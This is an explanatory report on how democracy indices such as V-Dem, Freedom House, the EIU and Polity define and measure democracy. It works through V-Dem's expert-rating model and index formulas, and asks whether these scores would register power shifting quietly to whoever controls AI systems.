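# Democracy Indices and Their Ability to Detect AI-Driven Concentration of Power

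## What democracy indices measure and what is asked of them

A democracy index is a yearly numerical score of how democratic a country is. Researchers build it from the answers to many narrower questions on subjects such as vote counts, judges and newspapers. They ask the same questions about every country so that users can compare countries with each other and over time. The best-known indices come from the V-Dem project, Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) and the Polity project. Governments, investors, journalists and political scientists use them to learn whether countries are becoming more or less democratic.

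If a few people or firms who control artificial intelligence (AI) systems came to decide most of what matters in a country, its democracy scores might stay level as long as it still held fair elections, its courts stayed open and its parliament voted on every bill. Whether they would depends partly on how researchers gather and combine their evidence, and partly on how they define democracy, which they disagree about.

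### Conceptions of democracy

*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on the meaning of democracy beyond "a vague notion of rule by the people". It identifies seven principles of democracy in the scholarly literature, and V-Dem publishes indices for five of them: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian democracy. The other two are that a majority must be able to carry out its will and that it must not disregard minorities, and V-Dem found no defensible way to measure them fully. Indices also disagree about specific features of democracy. *Measuring Democracy* (Black and Siekierski, 2024), written for Canadian parliamentarians, notes that one index treats compulsory voting as democratic and another treats it as undemocratic.

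On the minimal conception, the narrowest in common use, a country is a democracy if parties compete in regular, free and fair elections and voters can turn the government out. Freedom House has long kept a separate list of "electoral democracies" in roughly this sense. Kekic's *The Economist Intelligence Unit's index of democracy*, the article that launched the EIU's index, shows how much the choice of definition matters: at the end of 2005 Freedom House counted 122 electoral democracies but rated only 89 of them as free. Researchers can check with some confidence whether a country meets a minimal definition. But as the statistics magazine *Significance* has pointed out, a narrower definition may make measurement more reliable without making it more valid as a measure of what people mean by democracy.

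Somewhat wider is polyarchy, the political scientist Robert Dahl's name for the set of institutions that rule by the people requires in practice. Kekic lists eight requirements:

- almost all adult citizens may vote;
- almost all may stand for office;
- political leaders may compete for votes;
- elections are free and fair;
- citizens may form and join parties and other organisations;
- they may express themselves on any political issue;
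- diverse sources of information exist and the law protects them;
- government policies depend on votes and other expressions of preference.

Unlike the others, which describe rights and procedures, the eighth describes a result: what people vote for affects what the government does. It seems quite possible for a country to keep the first seven and lose the eighth. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI), which follows Dahl, has five components: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and suffrage. No separate component measures whether policy follows votes. Coppedge and colleagues also acknowledge that a country can score highly on two of the five, elected officials and suffrage, by meeting formal criteria.

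Liberal conceptions add protection against the state and against the majority: civil liberties, the rule of law, and courts and legislatures that can restrain the executive. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) combines these with the EDI. Egalitarian conceptions hold that a legal right is of little use to someone without the education, health or money to exercise it. In V-Dem's version, all groups should ideally have the same capability to take part, put issues on the agenda and influence policy. The EIU broadens its conception differently, by including political culture and how well government functions. Kekic argues for including the functioning of government because democracy becomes an "empty shell" if nobody carries out what voters and their representatives decide. He leaves out economic and social wellbeing, reasoning that a democracy may choose many different social outcomes.

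The imagined country, with its fair elections and its few controllers of AI, has not become less democratic on the minimal conception, because the government can still lose an election. It has become less democratic by Dahl's eighth requirement, and probably by the egalitarian standard as well. An unchanged score could therefore measure elections accurately and still mislead a reader who wanted to know who governs.

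### The vocabulary of measurement

Every index is built from indicators. An indicator is a single question about a political system that someone answers for one country and one year, such as Freedom House's "Is there an independent judiciary?"

Judicial independence is a latent trait, a property that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer. A teacher similarly infers how well a pupil understands algebra from the pupil's written answers. Anyone can read a court's judgment, but it does not show whether the judge feared pressure from the ministry.

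For traits of this kind, V-Dem relies on expert-coded indicators, which people who know the country score by judgment. For others it uses observable indicators, which a researcher can look up or count. V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the length of a president's term as an example. Some authors call the two kinds "subjective" and "objective", but this slightly overstates the difference, because someone still has to decide what to count and where to draw the lines. For example, the EIU chose 20% as the share of parliamentary seats that women must exceed for a country to earn a full point.

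Aggregation combines many answers into one score, as when a school turns a year's marks into a final grade. A school that averages the marks lets good ones in history make up for bad ones in physics, while a school that requires a pass in every subject does not. Makers of indices must likewise choose whether strengths can offset weaknesses or one weakness can lower the whole score.

Political scientists call a substantial fall in a country's democracy score autocratization, whatever the starting level, or backsliding if the country was a democracy. For example, a government might take over television stations that criticize it one year and fill the election commission with its friends the next. Most scholars agree that, unlike a coup, the process is gradual. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) reports that they disagree about whether a change in norms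 or rhetoric counts when no institution has changed. One of the most prominent definitions the guide cites is the "state-led" weakening or elimination of political institutions. A drift of power towards private firms that left every institution intact would fall outside that definition, because it would be neither state-led nor a weakening of institutions.

The AI question depends on the distinction between formal institutions and de facto power. Formal institutions are the offices, procedures and rights set out in law, such as elections, courts and legislatures. De facto power is the ability to decide outcomes, whoever holds the legal authority. In a village football club, the elected committee is the formal institution, but if it never opposes the businessman who pays for the pitch, he has de facto power.

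The indices consider how institutions work in practice as well as their formal rules. Where V-Dem has data on both law and practice, Coppedge and colleagues build the indices mainly from the data on practice. The methodology of Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* (2026) also gives practice more weight than legal guarantees. But an assessment of how an institution works in practice can leave out who outside it has gained power, which is the question that matters for AI.

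### The four indices and their users

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It has published annual reports since 2017, using data that for some countries go back to 1789. Black and Siekierski judge that it is probably the index political scientists endorse most widely, and European governments use its reports to guide policy, according to the Shanker Institute (2026), an American research body.

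In 1972, Freedom House, a non-profit organisation in Washington, D.C., launched the survey now called *Freedom in the World*. The survey rates individual freedom rather than democracy itself, but journalists and academics often treat it as a measure of democracy, and United States government bodies have used it to guide decisions on foreign aid.

The EIU is the research and analysis division of The Economist Group in London, and has published its Democracy Index since 2006. Its main audience is business. The foreword to the EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) says that, for businesses, institutional strength affects how predictable regulation is and the likely return on capital.

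The Center for Systemic Peace in Virginia produces Polity, which builds on data that the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr and his collaborators first collected in the twentieth century. The center reports in *The Polity Project* that academic, policy and intelligence analysts use Polity and often challenge its codings. But its data stop at 2018, and its main funder withdrew in early 2020.

Polity therefore has no scores for the years in which AI might have begun to matter politically. It is useful only for studying earlier periods, and it covers only the institutions of central government and the political groups that act under their authority.

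Governments care how democracy indices rate them. In March 2024 India announced its own democracy index, reportedly because it feared that poor scores from V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU might hurt its credit rating. V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret, partly to protect those in repressive countries and partly because some governments have a motive to influence the ratings.

Most users want to know whether democracy is improving or declining, and for 2025 they could find several answers. The EIU reported a stabilisation after eight years of decline, with scores unchanged or improving in almost 75% of countries. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) found that the level of democracy for the average citizen of the world was back to that of 1978. The campaigning organisation Democracy Without Borders noted that, in Freedom House's data, countries with falling scores outnumbered those with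 rising scores for the twentieth year running.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. The EIU's figure is based on a count of countries and compares one year with the next. An average over citizens gives India vastly more weight than Iceland, and a comparison with 1978 includes many years of losses. When V-Dem's Steering Committee looked at individual countries over the past year alone, it also found democracy relatively stable in the vast majority of them. Much of the public argument about whether democracy is in decline comes from readers who confuse these figures, but some of it is about whether the scores are right.

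### False alarms and missed changes

An instrument for detecting change can report a decline that did not happen, which is a false alarm, or fail to report one that did, which is a missed change.

The long-running dispute about expert ratings is over whether they report democratic declines that did not happen. Baron and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell how experts weigh one event against another, or how far popular accounts of democratic decline have influenced their answers. If most experts err in the same direction, recruiting more of them does not help. V-Dem's researchers reply that they have found no evidence of such widely held biases among their experts. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way also object to particular scores, such as the decline V-Dem recorded in Ukrainian democracy after protesters toppled the autocratic government of Viktor Yanukovych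 in 2014. Because the experts do not publish their reasons, outsiders cannot check why they gave that score.

To avoid relying on expert judgment, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng use observable indicators, such as the competitiveness of elections, term limits on leaders and the number of journalists in prison. But these indicators can miss democratic decline. Baron and colleagues compared an index of observable indicators with V-Dem's index for Turkey and found that the two moved together from 2000 until about 2012. V-Dem's score then fell so steeply that only five other countries lost as much over the same period, while the index of observable indicators stayed roughly level until 2020.

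When two measures disagree, other evidence is needed to show which is wrong. Turkey's government violently repressed protests in 2013, and after the failed coup of 2016 it declared a state of emergency and arrested many opponents. None of this changed a term limit or banned an opposition party, so the observable indicators captured little of it. These events support Baron and colleagues' conclusion that those indicators probably understate Turkey's decline.

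The question about AI is whether the indices would miss a change, which is harder to catch than a false alarm. People can see and dispute a falling score, but an unchanged score seldom prompts anyone to investigate. Freedom House's procedure adds to the difficulty, because its analysts start from last year's score and typically change it only when a real-world development warrants it, such as a crackdown on the media. They only occasionally register gradual change without a signal event. There might be no such event if power passed to the owners of AI systems one contract or one delegated decision at a time.

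Critics have already described this kind of failure in very small countries. The political scientists Jan Erk and Wouter Veenendaal argue that Freedom House rates microstates such as Palau and the Seychelles too generously. They say it gives credit for formal features, such as constitutional restraints on the executive, and overlooks how influence actually works, such as the role of kinship networks in political appointments. They partly blame a shortage of information about these countries, which leads analysts to rely on what the constitution says. The same error should be less likely in a large democracy, where many more reporters and scholars are watching, but how much less likely depends on whether outsiders can see the new kind of influence.

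## How V-Dem turns expert answers into estimates

About half of V-Dem's data come from experts' judgments, so its scores depend on what those experts can observe in a country and how they describe it. V-Dem uses experts because counts of known events can miss repression. A count of known political killings would be zero in a country whose government kills nobody, and might also be zero in one whose government kills its opponents and hides the bodies. Lindberg and Medzihorsky (2020), in *Data for Politics*, make the same point about journalists. The number harassed in a year is usually zero in both Sweden and North Korea, but in North Korea this is because hardly anyone dares to criticize the government. An expert can judge what would happen to a North Korean journalist who did.

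V-Dem's question is "Is there freedom from political killings?" It covers only killings by the state or its agents, without due process of law, that aim to eliminate political opponents. For each year, experts choose one of five answers about how far the authorities respect this freedom:

- 0, not respected: killings are systematic, and top leaders typically incite and approve them;
- 1, weakly respected: killings are frequent, and top leaders do not actively work to prevent them;
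- 2, somewhat respected: killings are occasional, and top leaders typically do not incite or approve them;
- 3, mostly respected: there are a few isolated killings, which top leaders do not incite or approve;
- 4, fully respected: there are no political killings.

Each expert has to decide where "occasional" ends and "frequent" begins. Even the top answer requires judgment, because two experts who know of no killings may disagree about whether the authorities fully respect the right.

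### Who answers

V-Dem groups its questions into surveys by subject, such as elections, the judiciary and civil liberty, and tries to find at least five experts for each survey in each country. Coppedge and colleagues report an average of 5.1 for the 2026 release. V-Dem usually recruits seven or more because some experts never start or finish.

V-Dem looks for experts with documented knowledge of the subject, usually an advanced degree, a record of publications or a career as, for example, a judge or journalist. It also looks for seriousness and impartiality, and it rejects candidates who are closely associated with a party or with senior officials. At least three of the five experts should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, a rule meant to prevent a Western or Northern bias. V-Dem makes exceptions where taking part would endanger people or where few qualified residents are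 independent of the government. It tries to mix professions and institutions, although about 70% of its experts work at universities.

The experts work alone, through a website, for a small fee. They state their confidence in each rating as a percentage. V-Dem publishes the individual ratings but withholds the experts' names, even for countries that are free today, because nobody can predict which of those countries will become repressive later.

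Each year the experts rate the previous year, and V-Dem publishes a new dataset in March. The 2026 release added ratings of 2025 for 182 countries. Between 1,200 and 1,700 experts take part in each update. The new data can change the estimates for earlier years.

The experts often disagree. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, examined the answers of 1,048 experts to the question on political killings. All the experts on Germany gave the Holocaust years the lowest rating and recent years the highest. But one expert on Canada described killings as occasional until the 1960s, while all the others considered the country free of them since 1900. One expert on Russia rated the Stalin years as freer from political killings than other periods. Most experts on Turkey and Russia saw similar rises and falls over time but rated the levels quite differently.

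### Thresholds and errors

Disagreements like these have at least two causes. Experts may use the same words differently, which statisticians call differential item functioning, or they may make mistakes. V-Dem uses a measurement model to try to separate the two. The model comes from item response theory, a family of statistical methods developed for educational tests. Researchers use these methods to estimate both how able the pupils are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. V-Dem similarly uses one set of ratings to estimate both the situation in each country and how each expert rates.

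Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, start from the assumption that political killings have a true level in each country and year, somewhere on a continuous scale. They call it z, and higher values mean more freedom from killings. An expert does not see z itself but perceives it with an error:

perceived value = z + error

The typical size of an expert's errors is σ, so a reliable expert has a small σ. The errors are random and are positive as often as negative.

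The expert then turns this perception into one of five answers. The model represents how the expert understands the wording of the answers with four thresholds, which divide the scale into five ranges. A perception below the first threshold leads to an answer of 0, one between the first and second leads to a 1, and so on. Thresholds may differ between experts.

These assumptions give the probability of each answer:

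Pr(y = k) = F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

Here y is the rating, τₖ is the expert's k-th threshold, and F(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first term is the probability that the perception falls below the upper edge of category k. Subtracting the second term removes the cases in which it falls below the lower edge. The formula counts categories from 1, so an answer of 0 is category 1. The lowest category has no lower edge and the highest has no upper edge, so their outer thresholds are minus and plus infinity.

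Suppose the true value is 0.3, and Anna, an expert with σ = 0.5, has thresholds at −1, 0, 1 and 2. She answers 2 if her perception falls between 0 and 1. The upper edge is (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 standard errors above the true value, and the lower edge is 0.6 below it. The probability that she answers 2 is F(1.4) − F(−0.6) = 0.919 − 0.274 = 0.645.

Ben is as reliable as Anna but stricter, with thresholds at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. He answers 2 only if he perceives a value above 0.5. His most likely answer is 1, which has a probability of F(0.4) − F(−1.6), or about 0.60. Clara has the same thresholds as Anna but makes much larger errors, with σ = 2.

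| Answer | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not respected | 0.5% | 5.5% | 25.8% |
| 1, weakly respected | 27.0% | 60.1% | 18.3% |
| 2, somewhat respected | 64.5% | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| 3, mostly respected | 8.0% | 0.8% | 16.6% |
| 4, fully respected | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.8% |

Clara's answers are close to random. Anna and Ben usually give different answers, but the two answers are consistent once their thresholds are known. Anna's 2 means she perceived a value between 0 and 1, and Ben's 1 means he perceived a value between −0.5 and 0.5. These ranges overlap from 0 to 0.5, and the true value lies within that overlap.

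### Why the raw average misleads

Many expert surveys publish the average rating. Over many ratings of this case, Anna would average about 1.8 and Ben about 1.3. If five experts like Anna rated one country and five like Ben rated another, the first would appear about half a point freer even if the two were equally free.

The same thing can happen within one country over time. If three of five experts like Anna left and V-Dem replaced them with three like Ben, the expected average would drop from 1.8 to 1.5, which would look like a decline even though nothing in the country had changed.

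A simple average also gives Clara's rating as much weight as Anna's. V-Dem's model instead estimates the true value as roughly a weighted average of what the experts perceived, with more weight for more reliable experts. It estimates reliability from how consistently an expert's ratings rise and fall with those of colleagues who rated the same cases. Ben can therefore count as fully reliable even though he usually gives lower ratings than Anna, as long as he notices the same changes.

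### What the model assumes in advance

Five experts per country provide too little information to estimate all these quantities from their answers alone. V-Dem's Bayesian model therefore also uses prior distributions for reliability, thresholds and the true values. These are assumptions about how plausible different values are before seeing the data.

The model measures each expert's reliability as 1/σ, which is larger for better experts. The prior for 1/σ is a normal distribution with a mean of 1, cut off at zero to exclude negative values. This cut-off reflects the assumption that every expert knows which end of the scale is which. The model can give a weight close to zero to the expert who rated Stalin's Russia as unusually free, but it cannot reverse that expert's ratings.

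For thresholds, the model pools information across experts. Consider an expert on a Nordic country who has answered 4 for every year since 1945. Those ratings contain almost no information about where this expert would separate "weakly" from "somewhat" respected. The model therefore assumes that the expert's thresholds lie close to the average for experts on the same country, and that this country average lies close to a world average:

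- expert's threshold ~ N(country average, 0.2)
- country average ~ N(world average, 0.2)
- world average ~ N(0, 6)

N stands for a normal distribution, the first number in brackets is its centre, and the second sets its spread. The thresholds in these lines are the earlier ones divided by σ. The small spreads in the first two lines reflect the assumption that experts may differ, but probably not by much, so the model estimates a gap as wide as the one between Anna and Ben only if the ratings contain a lot of evidence for it. Pemstein and colleagues concede that the value of 0.2 is somewhat arbitrary, although they chose it after much experimentation. In the 2026 edition, the wide prior for the world average replaced a uniform distribution between −6 and 6. It gives roughly the same estimates and makes the computation more likely to settle on a stable answer.

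The third prior concerns the true value. Most models of this kind start every country and year from the same average value, but V-Dem found that this pulled extreme cases towards the middle. In one test, the estimate for the Netherlands fell in 2013–2014, although this was the only period in which all the experts agreed that the country was free from political killings.

V-Dem therefore starts its estimate for each case from the average of that case's ratings, weighted by the experts' stated confidence and put on a common scale. In effect, it assumes at first that all experts use the words in the same way, and drops this assumption where the data contradict it. This is reasonable, but the model improves on a raw average only where it has enough information about how experts differ. Elsewhere, much of the average's error can remain.

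### Linking countries

The probability formula uses only the difference between the thresholds and the true value, τ − z. If all the thresholds of a country's experts and its true value were 0.5 higher, every probability would be the same. V-Dem therefore cannot tell from that country's ratings alone whether its experts are strict or its police are violent. It needs experts on different countries to rate some of the same cases.

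Bridge coders help V-Dem compare experts' thresholds across countries. A bridge coder rates a second country over many years, for example from 1900 or 2005 to the present. If a bridge coder gives both countries the same rating, but the local experts' averages differ by half a point, the gap probably comes from the local experts' thresholds. Over 600 experts, or about 12%, have done bridge coding, and they rate 2.5 countries on average.

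Lateral coders rate several additional countries for a single year, typically 2012. About 350 experts have done this, covering an average of 5.5 countries each. V-Dem at first used their ratings like any others, but this made some countries' scores jump in the year the lateral coders had rated. Since the 2020 release, it has used lateral ratings only to estimate the experts' thresholds and reliability.

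Few experts know a second country well enough to rate it, so V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of an imaginary country. A vignette on political killings might describe a country where police shot two opposition organisers and the government put the officers on trial. Anna and Ben have the same information about this country, so if she answers 3 and he answers 2, the difference must come from how they use the scale or from a slip.

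V-Dem tries to place each vignette near the boundary between two answers, where it reveals most about an expert's thresholds. The model treats the vignette like another country, except that experts from all over the world have rated it. Experts may decline to rate vignettes, but the share of returning experts who rate them often approaches 80%. After each update, V-Dem checks whether experts rank the vignettes in a consistent order and rewrites some of those they rank inconsistently.

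Even with these links, Coppedge and colleagues do not consider the problem of comparing countries fully solved. Comparing a country with itself ten years earlier is safer as long as the same experts rated both years and kept the same standards.

### Why V-Dem does not smooth over time

Political institutions usually change slowly, so last year's value is a good guess for this year's. Some statistical models therefore pull each year's estimate towards those of neighbouring years, which makes the estimates more precise when little changes.

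V-Dem tried models that smooth estimates across years but rejected them because they distorted sudden changes. Every expert had given Germany the lowest rating for the years of the Holocaust, but the high ratings for the post-war years pulled the Holocaust estimates well above what the experts had meant. V-Dem's researchers could reduce the problem by exempting years with large jumps, but then they had to decide arbitrarily what counted as large. In some countries with few experts and generally low ratings, smoothing also caused the very low estimate for a bad year to pull down the estimates for the years before it, even when the experts had rated those years higher.

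The current model does not tie one year's true value to the next, but it must account for the fact that experts seldom judge each year afresh. They tend to rate whole periods, and V-Dem's website lets them drag one answer across many years. If the model treated seventy identical ratings of post-war Sweden as seventy separate judgments, it would produce extraordinarily high estimates of the experts' reliability.

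V-Dem avoids this by merging any stretch of years in which no expert changed a rating into a single observation. Seventy years of agreement then count as one instance, so the experts appear less reliable and the estimates less certain. Pemstein and colleagues think this probably overstates the uncertainty, but they prefer that to understating it.

### The published estimate

The model can't be solved with a formula, so a computer draws many sets of values that fit both the ratings and the priors. V-Dem keeps 1,800 draws for each question. For freedom from political killings in one country and year, the published estimate is the median of the 1,800 values of z. The credibility interval is the narrowest range that contains 68% of them.

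This interval is narrower than the more familiar 95% interval. If the model is right, the true value has about a one in three chance of lying outside it. The interval is wider when there are fewer experts, or when they disagree more or seem less reliable.

V-Dem publishes the estimate on several scales. The main scale usually runs from about −5 to 5 and suits statistical work. Another converts the estimate back to the original 0 to 4 scale. If the model gives a 90% probability that a typical expert would answer 4 and a 10% probability of an answer of 3, the converted score is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9. The converted score is easier to read, but equal differences in it need not mean equal changes in the country.

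V-Dem advises users to judge whether a country has changed by checking whether the intervals for the two years overlap. If they do not, users can be confident that the difference is more than measurement error. Pemstein and colleagues call this a reasonable rule of thumb but prefer to calculate the probability of a change from all the draws. V-Dem then combines such estimates into indices that reflect their uncertainty.

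### Do such models beat averages?

Nobody knows the true level of political killings, so the estimates can't be checked against it. Marquardt and Pemstein, who both helped develop V-Dem's model, therefore tested several such models on simulated data. They treated the average ratings on the political killings question as the true values and generated artificial ratings from them, keeping the real pattern of which expert had rated which country and year. Then they checked how closely each method could recover those values.

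They created 21 situations in which experts varied to different degrees in their reliability and their use of the scale. In the worst, about 18% of the experts tended to give higher ratings when the true value fell. They then compared six models with the plain average. One resembled V-Dem's current model, with separate thresholds and reliability for each expert.

This model was about as accurate as the average when the experts were fairly similar, and clearly more accurate in most situations when their reliability varied widely. When some experts were much stricter than others on every part of the scale, a simpler model that gave each expert a single number for strictness had smaller errors, but the researchers consider differences of that size very unlikely in real surveys. *Estimating Latent Traits from Expert Surveys* (2021), a later study by the same two researchers, again found that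 models perform about as well as averages when experts vary little and better when they vary a lot.

With the real ratings, where the true values are unknown, the models' estimates correlated highly with the raw averages. The largest gain was in precision. For Turkey and Russia, the confidence intervals around the raw averages spanned the whole scale in many years, which made it hard to tell one period from another. The models gave much narrower intervals for Russia once they discounted the unreliable expert.

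These results are good evidence that V-Dem's model handles differences between experts better than an average does. The simulated experts varied in how strict and how careful they were, but none of the 21 situations included an error that all experts shared, so the results are not evidence about how the model handles such errors.

### What the model cannot correct

An expert who misjudged a country in 2015 will probably misjudge it in the same way in 2016, because the expert still relies on the same sources and the same view of the government. Merging unchanged years into one period prevents the model from counting such an error once for each year. But if the expert changes a rating and carries the old misjudgment into the new period, the model treats the error as independent of the earlier one. Pemstein and colleagues hope to fix this in future work.

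Turnover among experts can also change a country's score when the country itself hasn't changed. Most of V-Dem's original experts rated their country's whole history since 1900, while later recruits rated only the years since 2005. Someone who compares 2020 with 2005 may use the scale differently from someone who compares it with 1940. V-Dem now asks new recruits to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well, so that they consider the longer history, and their ratings have come closer to those of the original experts. For recruits who joined before 2020, V-Dem adjusts the prior by the average difference between their ratings and the original experts' ratings of the same years. Turnover still matters most where few experts remain, because one changed rating moves an estimate based on four experts more than one based on six.

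The most serious limitation concerns errors that experts have in common. Pemstein and colleagues write that the model "largely assumes away the potential for systematic rater biases" unless differences in thresholds can account for them. Suppose that every expert's perception contains the same additional error b:

perceived value = z + b + individual error

With more experts, the individual errors increasingly cancel out, but b does not. The estimate moves closer to z + b instead of the true value z, and the interval around it narrows.

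If b were the same for all countries and years, it would shift the whole scale without affecting comparisons, but if it appeared in a particular year, it would look like a real change. For example, if all the experts became half a point more pessimistic in 2016, perhaps because they had read the same books, the estimates would show a false decline of half a point. The model could not account for this as stricter thresholds, because it gives each expert one set of thresholds for all years.

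Experts can also miss a real change. If freedom from political killings fell by half a point, but the government disguised the killings as car accidents and no expert found out, b would be plus half a point and would cancel the fall exactly. The experts would repeat last year's ratings, and the model would merge the new year with the previous ones into a single observation. The published score would stay level, and users couldn't tell from its credibility interval that it had missed a change.

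Most of V-Dem's safeguards do not help when experts make the same mistakes. Vignettes test how experts rate facts that V-Dem gives them, so they cannot show which facts the experts have missed. Bridge coders may rely on the same newspapers as the other experts. Since 2023 V-Dem has also used an algorithm to flag experts whose latest ratings look implausible, but it compares those ratings with the experts' own past ratings and those of their colleagues. Marquardt and Pemstein acknowledge that experts who make similar and consistent errors will agree reliably and can still be wrong. They think the best remedy is to choose experts who are unbiased, or at least biased in different ways, but add that this is hard to do and to check.

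If AI shifts power in ways that most experts on a country's courts, elections and media have not yet noticed, one expert in five might notice early and lower a rating. That would move the estimate a little and probably widen the uncertainty interval. But if this expert kept reporting changes that the other four did not, the model could estimate that this expert is less reliable and give their ratings less weight.

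## How V-Dem combines indicators and identifies autocratization

The measurement model gives V-Dem a separate estimate for each question, such as the one on political killings, but most users want one number per country. V-Dem therefore groups related indicators into sub-indices, combines five of these into the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI), and adds a liberal component to get the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI).

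*Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (V-Dem, 2026) shows how indicators are grouped into components and indices. The EDI draws on eight expert-coded indicators of clean elections, eight of freedom of expression and six of freedom of association. The LDI adds 19 more: ten on equality before the law and individual liberty, five on whether courts constrain the executive, and four on whether the legislature does. Freedom from political killings is one of the ten indicators in the first group, so a rise in killings can lower the LDI but not the EDI. V-Dem also asks how evenly socioeconomic groups share political power, but of its five democracy indices, only the egalitarian one uses the answers.

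### From indicators to sub-indices

V-Dem could simply average the eight indicators of freedom of expression. It instead uses Bayesian factor analysis, a method for estimating what several measures have in common. Governments that censor newspapers usually harass journalists as well, and the newspapers in their countries criticize them less. Factor analysis explains this pattern by a single underlying trait, in this case freedom of expression:

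indicator = λ × trait + u

The loading, λ, measures how closely the indicator follows the trait, and u is the part of the indicator that is unrelated to the other indicators. V-Dem publishes each indicator's uniqueness, which is the share of its variance that comes from u.

In a standard factor model of clean elections, the experts' overall judgment of whether the election was free and fair counts for about three times as much as electoral violence by groups outside the government. The overall judgment has a uniqueness (the share of its variance that the trait doesn't explain) of 0.304, and the violence indicator has a uniqueness of 0.640. An indicator's loading is the square root of 1 minus its uniqueness, which gives loadings of 0.83 and 0.60. Its weight in the estimate of the trait is proportional to its loading divided by its uniqueness, or 2.7 for the overall judgment and 0.9 for violence.

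Uniqueness differs even more among the indicators of freedom of association. It is 0.023 for the autonomy of opposition parties and 0.452 for the repression of civil society organisations, so the sub-index should follow party autonomy much more closely than civil society repression.

V-Dem lists one uniqueness score per indicator for the whole world, so the weights reflect how the indicators have usually moved together. This makes sense if an indicator that moves alone is probably wrong or reflects something peculiar to one country. But a new kind of political change might affect one indicator without affecting those that usually move with it. For example, newspapers might come to depend on a few AI firms close to the government and stop criticizing it, even though nobody censored them or harassed their journalists. The sub-index would then fall much less than if all eight indicators had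 fallen. V-Dem's Steering Committee says more generally that a substantial change in a democracy index reflects changes in several indicators.

V-Dem builds the other two sub-indices of the EDI differently. For the elected officials index, it applies rules to about twenty indicators of how the legislature, the head of state and the head of government come to office. The suffrage index is the share of adult citizens who have the right to vote.

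### The Electoral Democracy Index

All five sub-indices run from 0 to 1. If E stands for elected officials, S for suffrage, C for clean elections, A for freedom of association and X for freedom of expression, the formula is:

EDI = ½ × (E × S × C × A × X) + ½ × (E/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4)

The first half is a product, and the second is a weighted average in which elected officials and suffrage each count half as much as any other component, because a country can score highly on those two by meeting formal criteria.

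An imaginary country elects all its leaders and lets every adult vote, so E and S are both 1. Its elections and associations are nearly free, at 0.9 each, but its government puts some pressure on the press, so expression is 0.8. The product is 1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. The weighted average is 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.225 + 0.225 + 0.2 = 0.9. The EDI is halfway between them, at 0.774.

Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, combine a product with an average because they see merit in two views of how the parts of democracy fit together. On one view, which they trace to the political scientist Giovanni Sartori, every part is necessary. For example, the right of all adults to vote hardly matters if the government rigs the count. This is a reason to multiply, because a zero for any part makes the product zero.

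On the other view, strength in one part can partly make up for weakness in another, which is a reason to add the parts together. Swiss women could not vote in national elections before 1971, but they could join associations, protest and read independent newspapers. Italians under Mussolini could do none of these things, and it would be odd to treat the two countries as equally undemocratic because both restricted the vote. Coppedge and colleagues found no strong reason to prefer either view, so they gave the two halves equal weight.

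The choice of formula can affect how far a country's score falls. If expression in the imaginary country dropped from 0.8 to 0.6, the pure average would fall by 0.05, the EDI by 0.106 and the pure product by 0.162. The official EDI still correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with five alternatives, including these two, but much of this correlation probably comes from the huge differences between countries like Denmark and North Korea, which any sensible formula would pick up.

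The same loss also lowers the EDI less in a country that is already less free. If clean elections, association and expression all started at 0.5, with elected officials and suffrage still at 1, a fall of 0.2 in expression would lower the EDI by only 0.05, because the product of the five components is already small.

Experts rate election-specific indicators, such as the extent of fraud, only in election years, and V-Dem keeps those ratings until the next election. The Steering Committee points out that this limits how far a country's EDI can drop between elections.

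### The Liberal Democracy Index

The formula for the LDI combines the EDI with the liberal component, L:

LDI = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × EDI^1.585 × L

This formula again gives equal weight to adding and multiplying. The exponent 1.585 makes the EDI count for less when it is low. V-Dem chose it so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component would have an LDI of 0.5. Raising 0.5 to the power of 1.585 gives one third, and 0.25 × ⅓ + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × ⅓ × 1 = 0.5. Coppedge and colleagues say they arrived at the formula tentatively, after long discussion within the project.

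For the imaginary country, 0.774 to the power of 1.585 is 0.666. If L is 0.9, the LDI is 0.167 + 0.225 + 0.300, or about 0.69. If the courts and the legislature stopped restraining the government and L fell to 0.5, the LDI would be about 0.46. The table compares this drop with the effects of other changes to the same country, each made separately.

| Change | EDI | LDI |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.77 | 0.69 |
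| Freedom of expression falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Half of all adults lose the vote | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Unelected rulers replace all elected officials | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Liberal component falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.46 |

The formula reflects the idea that liberal institutions add most to democracy where elections already work. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* gives Slovakia and Jordan, a monarchy, the same liberal component score for 2025, 0.76. But Slovakia's EDI was 0.73 and Jordan's was 0.28, so Slovakia's LDI was 0.57 and Jordan's only 0.27.

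The last row of the table is the most relevant to AI. If ministers relied on AI systems that neither judges nor members of parliament could scrutinize, and experts noticed, the liberal component would fall, lowering the LDI but leaving the EDI unchanged.

### When a decline becomes an episode

Scores change a little every year, so V-Dem needs a rule for deciding which declines count as autocratization. Since 2024, the Democracy Report has used the Episodes of Regime Transformation method, which the political scientist Seraphine Maerz and her co-authors developed. A possible episode begins when a country's EDI score falls by more than 0.01 in a single year, and it counts as autocratization if the falls add up to more than 0.1 within several years. The method identifies democratization in the same way, using increases in the score.

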